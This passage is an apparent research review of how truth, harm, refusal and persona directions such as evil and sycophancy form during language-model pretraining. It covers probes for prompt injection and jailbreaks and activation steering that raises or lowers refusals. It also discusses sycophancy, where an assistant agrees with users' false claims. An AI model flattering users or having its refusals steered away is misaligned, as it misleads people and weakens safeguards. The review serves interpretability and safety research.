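Ravfogel and colleagues calculated the benefit in a simplified setting. Each training text has four tokens, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, both capitals are correct. Otherwise, both are random choices from a list of A capitals.

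Consider a model that has memorised every capital and is about to predict the last token. If it ignores the first pair, its best option is to give Tokyo a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ over the whole list. If it checks the first pair, it can be certain of Tokyo after a correct capital and guess evenly after a wrong one. For a long list, the losses are:

| Case | How often | Loss when ignoring the first pair | Loss when checking it |
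|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | ρ | −log ρ | 0 |
| Both random | 1 − ρ | log A − log(1 − ρ) | log A |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it and averaging over the two cases gives the saving:

saving = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ. It is largest, at 0.69, when half the texts are correct, and falls to 0.50 at ρ = 0.8, 0.056 at ρ = 0.99 and 0.008 at ρ = 0.999. Falsehoods must be common enough to be worth detecting, so a truth direction should form more slowly when the training text is very reliable.

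The calculation also suggests that a model memorises some facts before it develops a truth direction, because the direction is no use to it until then. For example, a model that hasn't learned the capital of France can't tell that "France Lima" is wrong.

### How a small transformer computes truth

In a model with a single layer, Ravfogel and colleagues could work out how the truth direction arises. The layer combines information from the country and the capital. For the country, it adds a vector for the expected capital and subtracts a vector for the country itself. For the capital, it adds a vector for the matching country and subtracts a vector for the capital. If all four vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, "France Lima" leaves

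r = Paris − Lima + Peru − France

For "France Paris", the expected capital is Paris and the matching country is France, so the four terms cancel and r = 0.

A linear probe can't use r directly because r points in a different direction for every wrong pair. The next operation, layer normalisation, solves this by dividing each activation by its length. Each activation contains a vector for the current word and one for its position in the text, both of length 1, plus half of r (the layer averages over the two tokens). Half of r adds 1 to the squared length for wrong pairs and nothing for correct ones, so the squared length is 3 for wrong pairs and 2 for correct ones. After normalisation, the position part has length 1/√2, or 0.71, for correct pairs and 1/√3, or 0.58, for wrong ones. A threshold of 0.64 along the position vector then separates all correct pairs from all wrong ones.

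The leftover vectors also affect the next prediction. After "France Lima Japan", the remaining Paris vector gives Paris the same score as Tokyo, so the model becomes less confident. After "France Paris Japan", the Paris vectors cancel and Tokyo alone has the highest score.

### Memorisation before separation

The researchers then trained one-layer models with no vectors fixed in advance, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches, the models had memorised the facts and predicted the right attribute on more than 99% of the correct texts, but they were just as confident after a wrong first pair. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe abruptly began to separate correct from incorrect texts. The models became less confident after wrong pairs at about the same time.

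Raising ρ to 0.999 delayed the separation, as expected, since the benefit falls as ρ rises. At ρ = 1 the separation never appeared in these models, probably because they learned to ignore the first pair. Small transformers with two to nine layers, trained on ordinary factual sentences, went through the same two phases.

These experiments explain something narrower than a general truth direction. Each sentence model's training data covered a single relation, such as where people work, so no model had to represent truth across topics. The data also contained no negated sentences. "True" meant only the attribute that usually accompanies a subject in that data, so a popular misconception would count as true.

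### The Pythia-6.9B checkpoints

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B. They placed a factual statement after other statements that were either all true or all false. For each checkpoint, they measured:

- how often the model completed the final statement correctly (memorisation)
- how much more uncertain it was after false statements than after true ones, measured by the entropy of its predictions
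- how well a linear probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true

| Step | Tokens | Memorisation | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 2.1B | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 6.3B | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 5,000 | 10.5B | 0.435 | 0.217 | 0.648 |
| 10,000 | 21B | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 42B | 0.655 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
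| 40,000 | 84B | 0.727 | 0.329 | 0.759 |
| 60,000 | 126B | 0.772 | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 210B | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.818 |
| 130,000 | 273B | 0.858 | 0.565 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 300B | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

With a threshold of 0.70, the onset lies between 21 and 42 billion tokens. With a threshold of 0.80, the probe first passes at 126 billion tokens but drops back below the threshold at 273 billion. The untrained network's score of 0.383 suggests that the measurements are noisy, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

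The researchers see something like the two phases, with a jump in memorisation followed by a slower rise in the entropy gap. The probe scores in the table give little support for that order, since they rose together with memorisation. At 6.3 billion tokens, memorisation had reached 28% of its final level, and the probe had covered 26% of the distance from 0.5 to its final score. By 42 billion tokens, the figures were 75% and 77%. The researchers suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training, which would blend many small two-phase curves into one gradual rise.

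They also found no sign that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the truth signal instead built up gradually over many layers. The theory therefore offers a plausible explanation of why a truth direction forms, but how large models compute it remains unknown.

### A million labelled statements

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a much larger test. They paired each fact from Wikidata, a public database, with a false version. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" became "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". The false answer was always the correct answer for another person or thing with the same relation, so the same answers appear in both true and false statements. The test covered 37 relations, and those used for testing were absent from the probe's training data, so the probe had to work on new topics.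 However, none of the statements contained "not".

They trained linear probes on checkpoints of OLMo 3, using up to a million labels and the activations at the last token of the prompt. They measured probe error as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0.

| Model | Checkpoint | Tokens | Probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | step 10,000 | 42B | 0.286 |
| 7B | end of main pretraining stage | 5.93T | 0.151 |
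| 7B | end of midtraining | 6.03T | 0.105 |
| 7B | released base model | 6.08T | 0.111 |
| 32B | step 15,000 | 126B | 0.177 |
| 32B | end of main pretraining stage | 5.5T | 0.103 |
| 32B | released base model | after the later stages | 0.072 |

In the 7B model, the error fell by 47% between 42 billion tokens and the end of the main stage. Midtraining cut it by another 30%, using less than 2% as much text. The test's format may explain part of this second drop, because it presents each statement as a user's message to an assistant, and the midtraining data included instructions.

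Even this test has some lexical shortcuts. For statements about people's given names, a classifier that used only the text scored an AUROC of 0.85, and Wu and Wei left those statements in the test set. The shortcut is the same at every checkpoint, so it can't explain the decline in error, but it inflates the early scores.

### The conflict with early emergence

Probe error in OLMo 3 was still falling after trillions of tokens, which suggests that the truth direction may not be complete early in training. The results from Amber suggested earlier completion, since accuracy for truthful answers rose early and then only fluctuated.

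Part of the conflict comes from how emergence is measured. The first OLMo 3 7B checkpoint has an AUROC of 0.714, so with a threshold of 0.70, truth has already emerged by 42 billion tokens. With a threshold of 0.90, it never emerges in the 7B model and emerges in the 32B model only after the main stage. The Amber probes may also have relied on quirks of TruthfulQA.

More fundamentally, probe error depends on both the facts the model has learned and the quality of the direction. Wu and Wei deliberately sampled both famous and obscure subjects. If a model has never learned where Bruce Darnell served, no truth direction can reveal whether a statement about it is correct. A good general direction could therefore exist by 42 billion tokens, and the error could keep falling afterwards only because the model learned more facts. In Pythia, memorisation and probe scores grow together, which fits this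 explanation.

Knowledge probably explains only part of the improvement. Supervised fine-tuning lowered OLMo 3 7B's error from 0.111 to about 0.096 with a million labels for finding the truth direction, and from 0.21 to 0.16 with only a thousand. Fine-tuning on example conversations is unlikely to teach a model many obscure facts, and the larger gain with few labels suggests that the direction became easier to find. The same may happen during pretraining, but separating this effect from growing knowledge would require testing each checkpoint only on facts it already completes correctly.

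In OLMo 3 7B, some information about truth transfers to new relations by 42 billion tokens, but probes keep getting better at reading truth until the end of midtraining, so the evidence rules out the idea that a truth direction is complete early in training. Probes could read the morally loaded verbs that Reblitz-Richardson tested far sooner, though that test had much stronger lexical shortcuts.

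### Truth, sycophancy and harm by model size

Wu and Wei tested only truth at intermediate checkpoints, but they compared six tasks in finished models. They used seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and a larger linear probe that reads every layer and scores every token. With a million labels, the error of each task approximately followed a power law:

E = A N^−α

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error expected at one billion parameters, and α sets how fast the error falls with size. For truth, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216, so doubling the size multiplies the error by 2^−0.216, or 0.86. The errors below come from the fitted curves, which differ from the measured values by at most 0.023.

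| Task | What the probe has to detect | 0.5B | 7B | 72B | Effect of doubling the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | a harmful request | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | × 0.75 |
| Sycophancy | agreement with a user's false claim | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | × 0.75 |
| Prompt injection | a harmful request hidden in data | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 | × 0.88 |
| Policy violation | content that breaks the stated rule | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 | × 0.89 |
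| Truth | a false statement | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 | × 0.86 |
| Jailbreak | a harmful request inside a jailbreak prompt | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | × 0.87 |

Harm was easier to read in the smallest model than truth was in the 7B model. To reach an error of 0.20 in the smallest model, the probe needed about 600 labels for harm, 5,200 for sycophancy and 310,000 for truth.

These gaps aren't a direct ranking of the concepts, because the tasks differ in other ways. A harmful request and its harmless counterpart typically differ in seven words, which gives a probe more cues than one swapped name. Despite an attempt to balance the words on the two sides, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 7,377.

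The sycophancy task is close to a truth test in conversational form, because the assistant always agrees in the same words and the label depends only on whether the user's claim is false. Wu and Wei built it from truth pairs in which the smallest Qwen2.5 assistant had judged both statements correctly, so that the models would know the facts. This filter may explain why sycophancy has a lower error than truth in the larger models, which would support the idea that missing knowledge accounts for much of the truth error. But passing the filter is weak evidence of knowledge, because only about one pair in eight passed, fewer than the one in four expected from random answers.

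The concepts that small models represent well in the table may not be the ones that large models learn first, because making a model larger has different effects from training it longer. More text exposes a model to more facts, while more parameters let it store more of what it has read and perform more computation on each token. Some abilities may never appear in a small model, however long it trains. For example, OLMo 2 7B never learned to answer country comparisons from the countries' true areas.

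In OLMo 3, more parameters did not make up for less training text. After 126 billion tokens, the 32B model had a truth error of 0.177. The 7B model had a lower error, 0.151, at the end of its main stage, when it had seen 47 times as much text.

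## When do models represent harm, and does refusal exist before safety training?

To refuse a request for help with a crime, an assistant has to recognize that the request is harmful and then decline it. These two abilities could arise at different points in training, since some assistants answer requests they recognize as harmful, and some refuse innocent questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A test for one ability can easily detect the other instead, because assistants mostly refuse harmful requests.

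### Separate directions for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that they refused. They took activations from fully trained assistants at two positions: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that introduce the assistant's reply. At each position, they computed one average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average the mismatched cases were closer to.

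| Request | At the end of the request, closer to | At the end of the prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | harmful requests | answered requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | harmless requests | refused requests |

Activations at the end of the request therefore follow harm, and those at the end of the prompt follow refusal.

A steering test supports the distinction between harm and refusal. Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harm direction to a harmless request changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the harm direction only encoded refusal, adding it should generally have left the reply at "No" too.

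The steering result holds better in some models than in others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that steering with a harm direction reversed a third of such replies in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, an initial effect disappeared in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with random ones.

How much the harm and refusal directions differ also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B they were most similar around layer 12 and least similar between layers 20 and 28. A study that uses one middle layer of an assistant may therefore measure a mixture of harm and refusal.

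### High scores in an untrained network

All of those results come from finished assistants. Maruyama and Pace (2026), in a report on the forum LessWrong, tracked how OLMo 3 7B represents harm over the course of its training. They used 39 checkpoints: the untrained network, 27 from the main stage of pretraining, seven from the two shorter stages after it, the base model, and three from post-training. The main-stage checkpoints are 1,000 steps (4.2 billion tokens) apart at first and 100,000 steps apart by the end. The last is from step 900,000 (3.8 trillion tokens), so they don't cover the final third of the main stage.

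The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails and covered seven categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. For each category and checkpoint, the researchers computed the difference of means between 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then tested it on up to 150 new prompts of each kind. They also computed a direction for general harm from all seven categories.

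All measurements come from layer 15, where the general direction had its highest AUROC in the final assistant. Using one layer makes the checkpoints comparable, but harm could have become readable earlier in a different layer.

AUROC was already around 0.9 in the untrained network, so the curve doesn't show when the model learned to represent harm. The early score must come from differences between the two collections, such as their vocabulary.

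The researchers then varied the test prompts to find out which differences mattered.

| Test prompts | AUROC in the untrained network | During training |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same collections | around 0.9 | stays high |
| The same prompts in different vocabulary | 0.6 to 0.8 for some categories, near 1 for violence and privacy | jumps up and down, high after post-training |
| Harmful prompts, and harmless versions with the same structure | near chance | rises fairly steadily |
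| Harmful prompts, and rephrased harmless versions | early scores are high again | irregular |

The third test is the best evidence that OLMo 3 learns something about harm during pretraining. It pairs harmful prompts from two other collections with copies in which harmless content replaces the harmful part. In an earlier draft, Maruyama and Pace put the untrained network's score on these pairs at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. When the harmless copies were also rephrased, the high early scores returned, so the directions must have been picking up sentence structure as well as vocabulary.

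As with the morally loaded verbs in OLMo 2, the rise could partly reflect the model learning that certain words go together. The result supports the claim that pretraining creates a harm-related representation, but the rise is too gradual to date precisely when that representation forms.

Two further checks show that the ordinary test can easily mislead. A truth direction, computed at the same layer from statements about cities, started well below its maximum and rose during pretraining. The high starting score for harm is therefore not an automatic result of the method, and probably comes from the harm datasets. The researchers also shuffled the harmful and harmless labels 20 times. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but individual runs varied more and more at later checkpoints, so late in training even a direction computed from shuffled labels can score well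 by luck.

### How the harm directions change

The seven categories followed nearly identical curves, and their average activations moved at the same times as the average for harmless prompts. Most of the change was therefore a general reorganisation of the model's activations. These results give no evidence that OLMo 3 learned about one category before another, such as violence before fraud.

Each category also had its own direction. The directions for violence, drugs, financial crime and other non-violent crime were similar, the one for privacy was the most different, and those for discrimination and hate speech fell in between. Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do.

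This arrangement formed early. Each category's similarity to general harm changed sharply by about step 1,000 and then stayed nearly level. The similarities among the categories changed most between the untrained network and step 100,000 (419 billion tokens), the next checkpoint in that comparison. But part of the arrangement was already visible in the untrained network, so it probably partly reflects shared vocabulary. An early, stable arrangement is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the categories by then.

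The largest single shift in the harm directions came between the base model and the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning. Later post-training changed them much less. A rotation of existing directions fits the evidence better than safety training creating the representation of harm. In the same model, Reblitz-Richardson tracked a set of three directions for broader moral content. Their cosine similarity to the directions at the end of pretraining rose from 0.869 at step 1,000 to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then lowered it to 0.757, a rotation of about 40 degrees, and the later stages left it almost unchanged.

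Comparisons of other base models with their assistants suggest the same. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found moral structure in base models, which post-training changed differently depending on the model family.

Maruyama and Pace also took directions from one checkpoint and tested them on all the others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but worked less well on post-training checkpoints. Those from about step 80,000 (336 billion tokens) onwards worked in both stages. The final assistant's directions began to work on checkpoints from around the same step.

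This suggests that a lasting direction related to harm forms in the first 6% of the main stage. But the test used the original BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts, so the direction could partly reflect differences in vocabulary. Repeating the test with the matched pairs would show how much.

### Influence on the assistant's refusals

A harm direction that only separates two sets of prompts shouldn't reliably control what an assistant does. Maruyama and Pace tested this by adding directions from six checkpoints to the final assistant's activations and using another language model to classify its replies. Without steering, the assistant refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions.

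Steering with directions from the earliest checkpoints made the assistant incoherent, and scaling those directions to the typical length of an activation didn't give reliable control over refusals. With directions from about step 100,000 onward, small pushes changed the refusal rate predictably, and the text usually stayed coherent. Directions from post-training had much stronger effects.

The directions may have become usable before step 100,000, since only six checkpoints were tested. As with Amber, steering the finished assistant doesn't show when earlier checkpoints began to use the directions themselves. An early direction may have worked at its own checkpoint but failed in the finished assistant because the model's activations had since rotated.

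Steering towards the concept of harm sometimes made the assistant refuse nearly everything, but steering away from it reduced refusals only modestly. The model's representation of harm therefore seems to be one of several things that affect refusal, and these results don't show where the others come from.

### Refusals by base models

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests too. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They wrote each request as a message from a user to an assistant and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

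Adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat model raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%. Further tests suggested that the base and chat versions of Qwen and Gemma used the same direction. Kissane and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism in those two models.

In an earlier paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues took refusal directions from chat models and applied them to the activations of four base models. The directions already separated harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, so the researchers suggested that fine-tuning repurposes an existing representation.

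That existing representation may be of harm rather than refusal. A "refusal direction" is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A chat model refuses most of the harmful prompts, so its refusal direction combines harm with refusal. The direction could therefore separate the same kinds of prompt in a base model that represents only harm.

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) argued more broadly that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, because simple classifiers could distinguish malicious prompts from normal ones with over 95% accuracy after the first few layers. The untrained OLMo 3's high score weakens this argument by showing that similar tests can succeed without any learned concept.

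### Directions carried from base model to assistant

If post-training only strengthened refusal, a refusal direction from the base model should also work in the assistant. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, and did the same for truth. They compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model with its instruct version (the finished assistant) and with a version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning.

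Truth directions transferred well from the base model to the instruct model. Each probe was trained on five of six sets of true and false statements and tested on the remaining set, with each set held out in turn. On the instruct model's activations, the base model's probes scored within four percentage points of the instruct model's own probes, three higher and three lower. The base model's truth directions also changed the instruct model's "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers about as strongly as the instruct model's own directions did.

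By contrast, the refusal directions of the base and instruct models had a very low cosine similarity. Du and colleagues added each direction to the activations for 100 harmless requests and measured how many the model then refused.

| Model steered | No steering | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1% | 59% | (the same) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
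| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The base direction had little effect on the instruct versions of Llama and Gemma, and a moderate effect on Qwen. In tests on harmful requests, it left the refusals of Llama and Gemma largely intact, but in Qwen it was nearly as effective as the chat model's own direction. The paper's conclusion that refusal transfers poorly therefore holds better for Llama and Gemma than for Qwen.

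The 85% for the SFT model is another exception. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning makes a model especially prone to refuse and that preference tuning later reduces this tendency. But different teams trained the SFT and instruct models from the same base model on different data, so the SFT model isn't an earlier stage of the instruct model, and many other things could explain the gap.

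The choice of token may explain part of the poor transfer. For each model, the researchers used the position and layer that gave the most effective direction. This was the last token of the prompt in Llama's instruct model and the fourth from last in the base model, whose shorter template puts that token at or near the end of the request. In assistants, Zhao and colleagues found that the end of the request represents harm rather than refusal. The low similarity may therefore partly result from comparing a harm direction with a refusal direction.

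### Early refusal or a later connection

These findings suggest two possibilities. Models may learn to refuse during pretraining, with post-training making them refuse more often. Or they may learn to represent harm during pretraining and acquire most of the link from harm to refusal afterwards.

Results from the OLMo models suggest that the connection forms later. In OLMo 3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.155 between the assistant's refusal direction and a base-model direction derived from the same kinds of request. Unrelated directions would typically score about 0.01, and 95% of random directions with a similar spread to the activations scored below 0.07. Estimates from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so noise doesn't explain the low similarity. The base model appears to contain a weak precursor of the assistant's direction.

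The precursor didn't grow closer to the assistant's direction over 13 checkpoints from the final stage of pretraining. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. This stage uses long documents and makes up less than 1% of pretraining, so the checkpoints can't show when the precursor formed or whether it changed earlier.

Results for OLMo 2 1B are similar. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found no direction in the base model that effectively controlled refusal. One was present after supervised fine-tuning, and its effect grew in later stages. The direction also partly matched the changes in activations caused by training on the opening words of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". This match is hard to explain if the direction was complete before post-training.

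The refusal direction also depends on the post-training method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared three methods on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Each method moved the direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions differed from one another. If pretraining had already fixed it, the methods should have produced more similar directions.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested directly whether refusal depends on harm. The experiment used 42 pairs of closely matched requests with opposite moral verdicts. Swapping activations between the two requests in a pair changed both the assistant's tendency to refuse and its moral judgement. The next step was to swap only the part of the activations that lay along selected directions, and to measure how much of the full effect remained:

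share reproduced = effect of the partial swap / effect of the full swap

| Part swapped in OLMo 3 | Effect on refusal | Effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 moral directions | 27% | 46% |
| Top 8 moral directions | 22% | 59% |
| Top 16 moral directions | 24% | 66% |

Swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Adding more moral directions strengthened the effect on judgement but not on refusal, so refusal seems to depend on harm rather than on the model's wider moral knowledge. The evidence is limited, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between refusal and judgement included zero, and about three-quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the 16 moral directions.

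Other models connect judgement and refusal differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, a comparable swap reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so refusal in that model seems to draw on broad moral content. In Qwen2.5 7B, refusal depended on more than the single harm direction, but the sample was too small to show how much more.

A link between harm and refusal that forms in post-training therefore better explains the assistant's refusal direction in the OLMo models, and probably in Llama and Gemma. Base models still have some mechanism for refusing, since they produce refusals by default and directions from chat models can make them produce more. A base model can learn that an assistant in a dialogue might decline a request, just as it learns how other characters speak, without stably linking refusal to harm. Qwen 1.5 is the best candidate for a base model that already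 had much of this link.

### Assistant transcripts in the pretraining data

A base model may also refuse because its pretraining data contains text written by AI assistants. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were trained after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their data could contain its replies. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* noted that the data for the next Qwen generation included instructions and text written by Qwen 1.5 models, and they suspected that Qwen 1.5 had similar data. Gemma 2's developers also filtered unsafe text out of its data, which could make refusals more likely by removing examples of compliance with harmful requests.

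LLaMA 1 offers a partial control because its web data predates ChatGPT. Its base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, so ChatGPT transcripts can't be the only source of refusal in base models. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's refusal direction often produced claims that the model didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. Kissane and colleagues found weaker evidence of a refusal mechanism shared by the base and chat models than they did for Qwen and Gemma. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could explain some of the difference.

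In one check, Pythia 12B, whose training data also predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests. With a longer introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although many of its replies were again claims that it was unable to help. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends largely on the character that the prompt describes.

OLMo 3's midtraining data contains assistant-like text, which is a similar complication, although *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) notes that this text lacks the special tokens used in post-training. The text can't explain the harm directions that Maruyama and Pace found at steps 80,000 and 100,000, because those steps come long before midtraining. The weak precursor of refusal is harder to interpret, because all 13 checkpoints used to track it come after midtraining.

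Data from late in pretraining can also affect refusal in ways that don't appear until preference tuning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pretraining data, one of which received safety data. After the same supervised fine-tuning, none of the other five refused at a significantly different rate from the safety version. Under the same preference tuning, the six versions diverged, and the safety version refused harmful requests most consistently.

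## When do traits such as malice and sycophancy appear, and what is known of deception?

Pretraining text is full of characters, and a model can better predict what they will do next if it represents traits such as cruelty and kindness. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait such as malice. Chen and colleagues developed a method for finding these vectors in finished assistants in 2025. Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted it to base models and tracked four traits through the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B.

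### How to extract a persona vector

The four traits are evil (seeking to harm or manipulate people), sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous. A researcher can simply instruct an assistant to act out a trait. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the team gave OLMo 3 a description of a character called Alex and the start of a sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". In one version of the description Alex enjoys hurting people, and in the other he has strong ethics. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

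1. The model continues 20 such sentences after each of five malicious descriptions and five opposite ones, writing up to 64 tokens each time.
2. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, acts as judge and scores every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.
3. The researchers keep only coherent continuations that express the intended character, with a threshold of 50 on both scores.
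4. They average the activations over the generated tokens at one layer and take the difference of means between the two sets of text.

To test the vector, they add it to the activations while the model continues 20 new sentences that say nothing about Alex's character. The push was half the typical length of an activation for three of the traits and 0.3 times that length for humour. The effect is

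Δ = average trait score with steering − average trait score without it

After 21 billion tokens of pretraining, for example, OLMo 3 continued the prompt "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business" by writing that he made things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, the model wrote that Alex killed his competitors, and the judge scored the text 89.5 for evil.

### The first usable vectors

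The researchers sampled 17 checkpoints, from 4.2 billion tokens to the released base model. They found no vectors at the first two. At the third, after 12.6 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of pretraining, they could extract vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness.

| Trait | First vector | First significant effect | Significant at every checkpoint from | Effect in the final base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
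| Impolite | 12.6B tokens | 12.6B (+16.9) | 12.6B | +38.1 |
| Evil | 12.6B | 12.6B (+9.7) | 29.4B | +16.5 |
| Sycophantic | 12.6B | 12.6B (+12.1) | 126B | +16.2 |
| Humorous | 21B | 29.4B (+2.0) | 2.97T | +5.3 |

Significant here means p < 0.05, without correction for multiple tests. The effects fluctuate between checkpoints. For sycophancy, the effect was +7.2 at 210 billion tokens, +42.5 at 415 billion and +22.1 at 1.25 trillion.

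Evil seems to have levelled off by about 29 billion tokens, which is later than the 12 billion or so the paper gives but still only 0.5% of pretraining. The effect for evil was +9.7 at 12.6 billion tokens and +20.4 at 29.4 billion, then fluctuated between about 10 and 20. Humour barely emerged.

The shared onset of the other three traits probably reflects the method, which needs usable text from the model. If the cruel and the kind descriptions of Alex both produce gibberish, the difference between the averages is mostly noise. Evil is a partial exception, because at 8.4 billion tokens the model wrote coherent continuations that weren't malicious enough to pass. But a representation of malice could exist before the model can write malicious text. In OLMo 2 1B, morally loaded verbs were already readable after 2.1 billion tokens.

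Once vectors could be extracted, how strongly they steered the model didn't depend much on how well it played the character. The share of continuations that expressed the trait generally rose during pretraining, but vectors from checkpoints with a low share could steer as strongly as those from later checkpoints.

### Controls and the judge

Strong steering in any direction might make text stranger, and a judge might read strange text as sinister. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore also steered with random vectors of the same length and with vectors computed from shuffled trait labels, repeating each control three times at each of five checkpoints. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large. For sycophancy, the controls mostly lowered the score. The effects therefore depend on the contrast between the two sets of text.

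The judge is a weaker part of the method. Two people agreed with it on 91% of comparisons, but these were easy cases, since each paired a text that the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70. Using a second judge model produced almost the same vectors, with cosine similarities of at least 0.93. Some scores are still questionable. In one example from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, Alex's manager asks whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. The steered text drifts into describing happy clients and a buzzing office, and it scored 79 for sycophancy. At early checkpoints, the sycophancy vector may partly encode general approval.

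### The claim about prevalence and simplicity

The paper states that each trait has its own onset, "ordered by how prevalent and behaviorally simple it is in pretraining". This explanation is an interpretation, because the researchers didn't count how often the traits occur in the training data or measure how complex they are. They list the influence of the data as a topic for future work.

Three of the four traits also share an onset, so there is little difference in timing to explain. Only humour clearly came later, and the comparison is uneven because the researchers steered humour at a different layer and less strongly. They report that steering for humour worked better in Apertus than in OLMo 3, so its weak effect may be partly specific to OLMo 3.

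If a trait counts as present only once its effect stays significant at every later checkpoint, the traits appear in the order impolite, evil, sycophantic, humorous. But each trait has only 20 test sentences, so a single noisy checkpoint can shift its estimated onset by tens of billions of tokens.

### How the vectors change

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (an angle of roughly 73 degrees) with those at the end of pretraining. Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints were much more similar, so the directions changed gradually, and they changed most early in pretraining.

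Vectors for the same trait can differ a lot even within a single model, so two vectors with a similarity of 0.3 may still represent the same trait. In the final base model, the researchers extracted the evil vector separately from descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were below 0.5, yet each vector could make the model more malicious on the other kinds of text. Evil therefore seems to be represented by several related directions, with each extraction method picking up a different mixture of them.

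The kind of malice also changed during pretraining. The researchers had a language model label each evil continuation with one of a psychologist's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, revenge for a wounded ego, idealism or sadism. Harm as a means to an end was common throughout, while sadism became more common early in pretraining. In the sycophantic continuations, indirectness (avoiding a problem instead of naming it) became less common. A vector extracted at 13 billion tokens may therefore represent a partly different trait from the vector of the same name extracted at 6 trillion.

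### Early vectors in the finished assistant

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added vectors from pretraining to the finished assistant, OLMo 3 7B Instruct. They conclude that early vectors still steer it. The size of the effect varies greatly between traits, as these changes on the 100-point scale show ("ns" means not significant):

| Source of the vector | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
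|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6B tokens | +0.1 | +4.7 | +0.8 (ns) | no vector |
| 29.4B | +1.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 (ns) | +0.1 (ns) |
| 210B | +5.2 | +9.0 | −0.1 (ns) | +0.2 |
| 2.97T | +4.8 | +11.1 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
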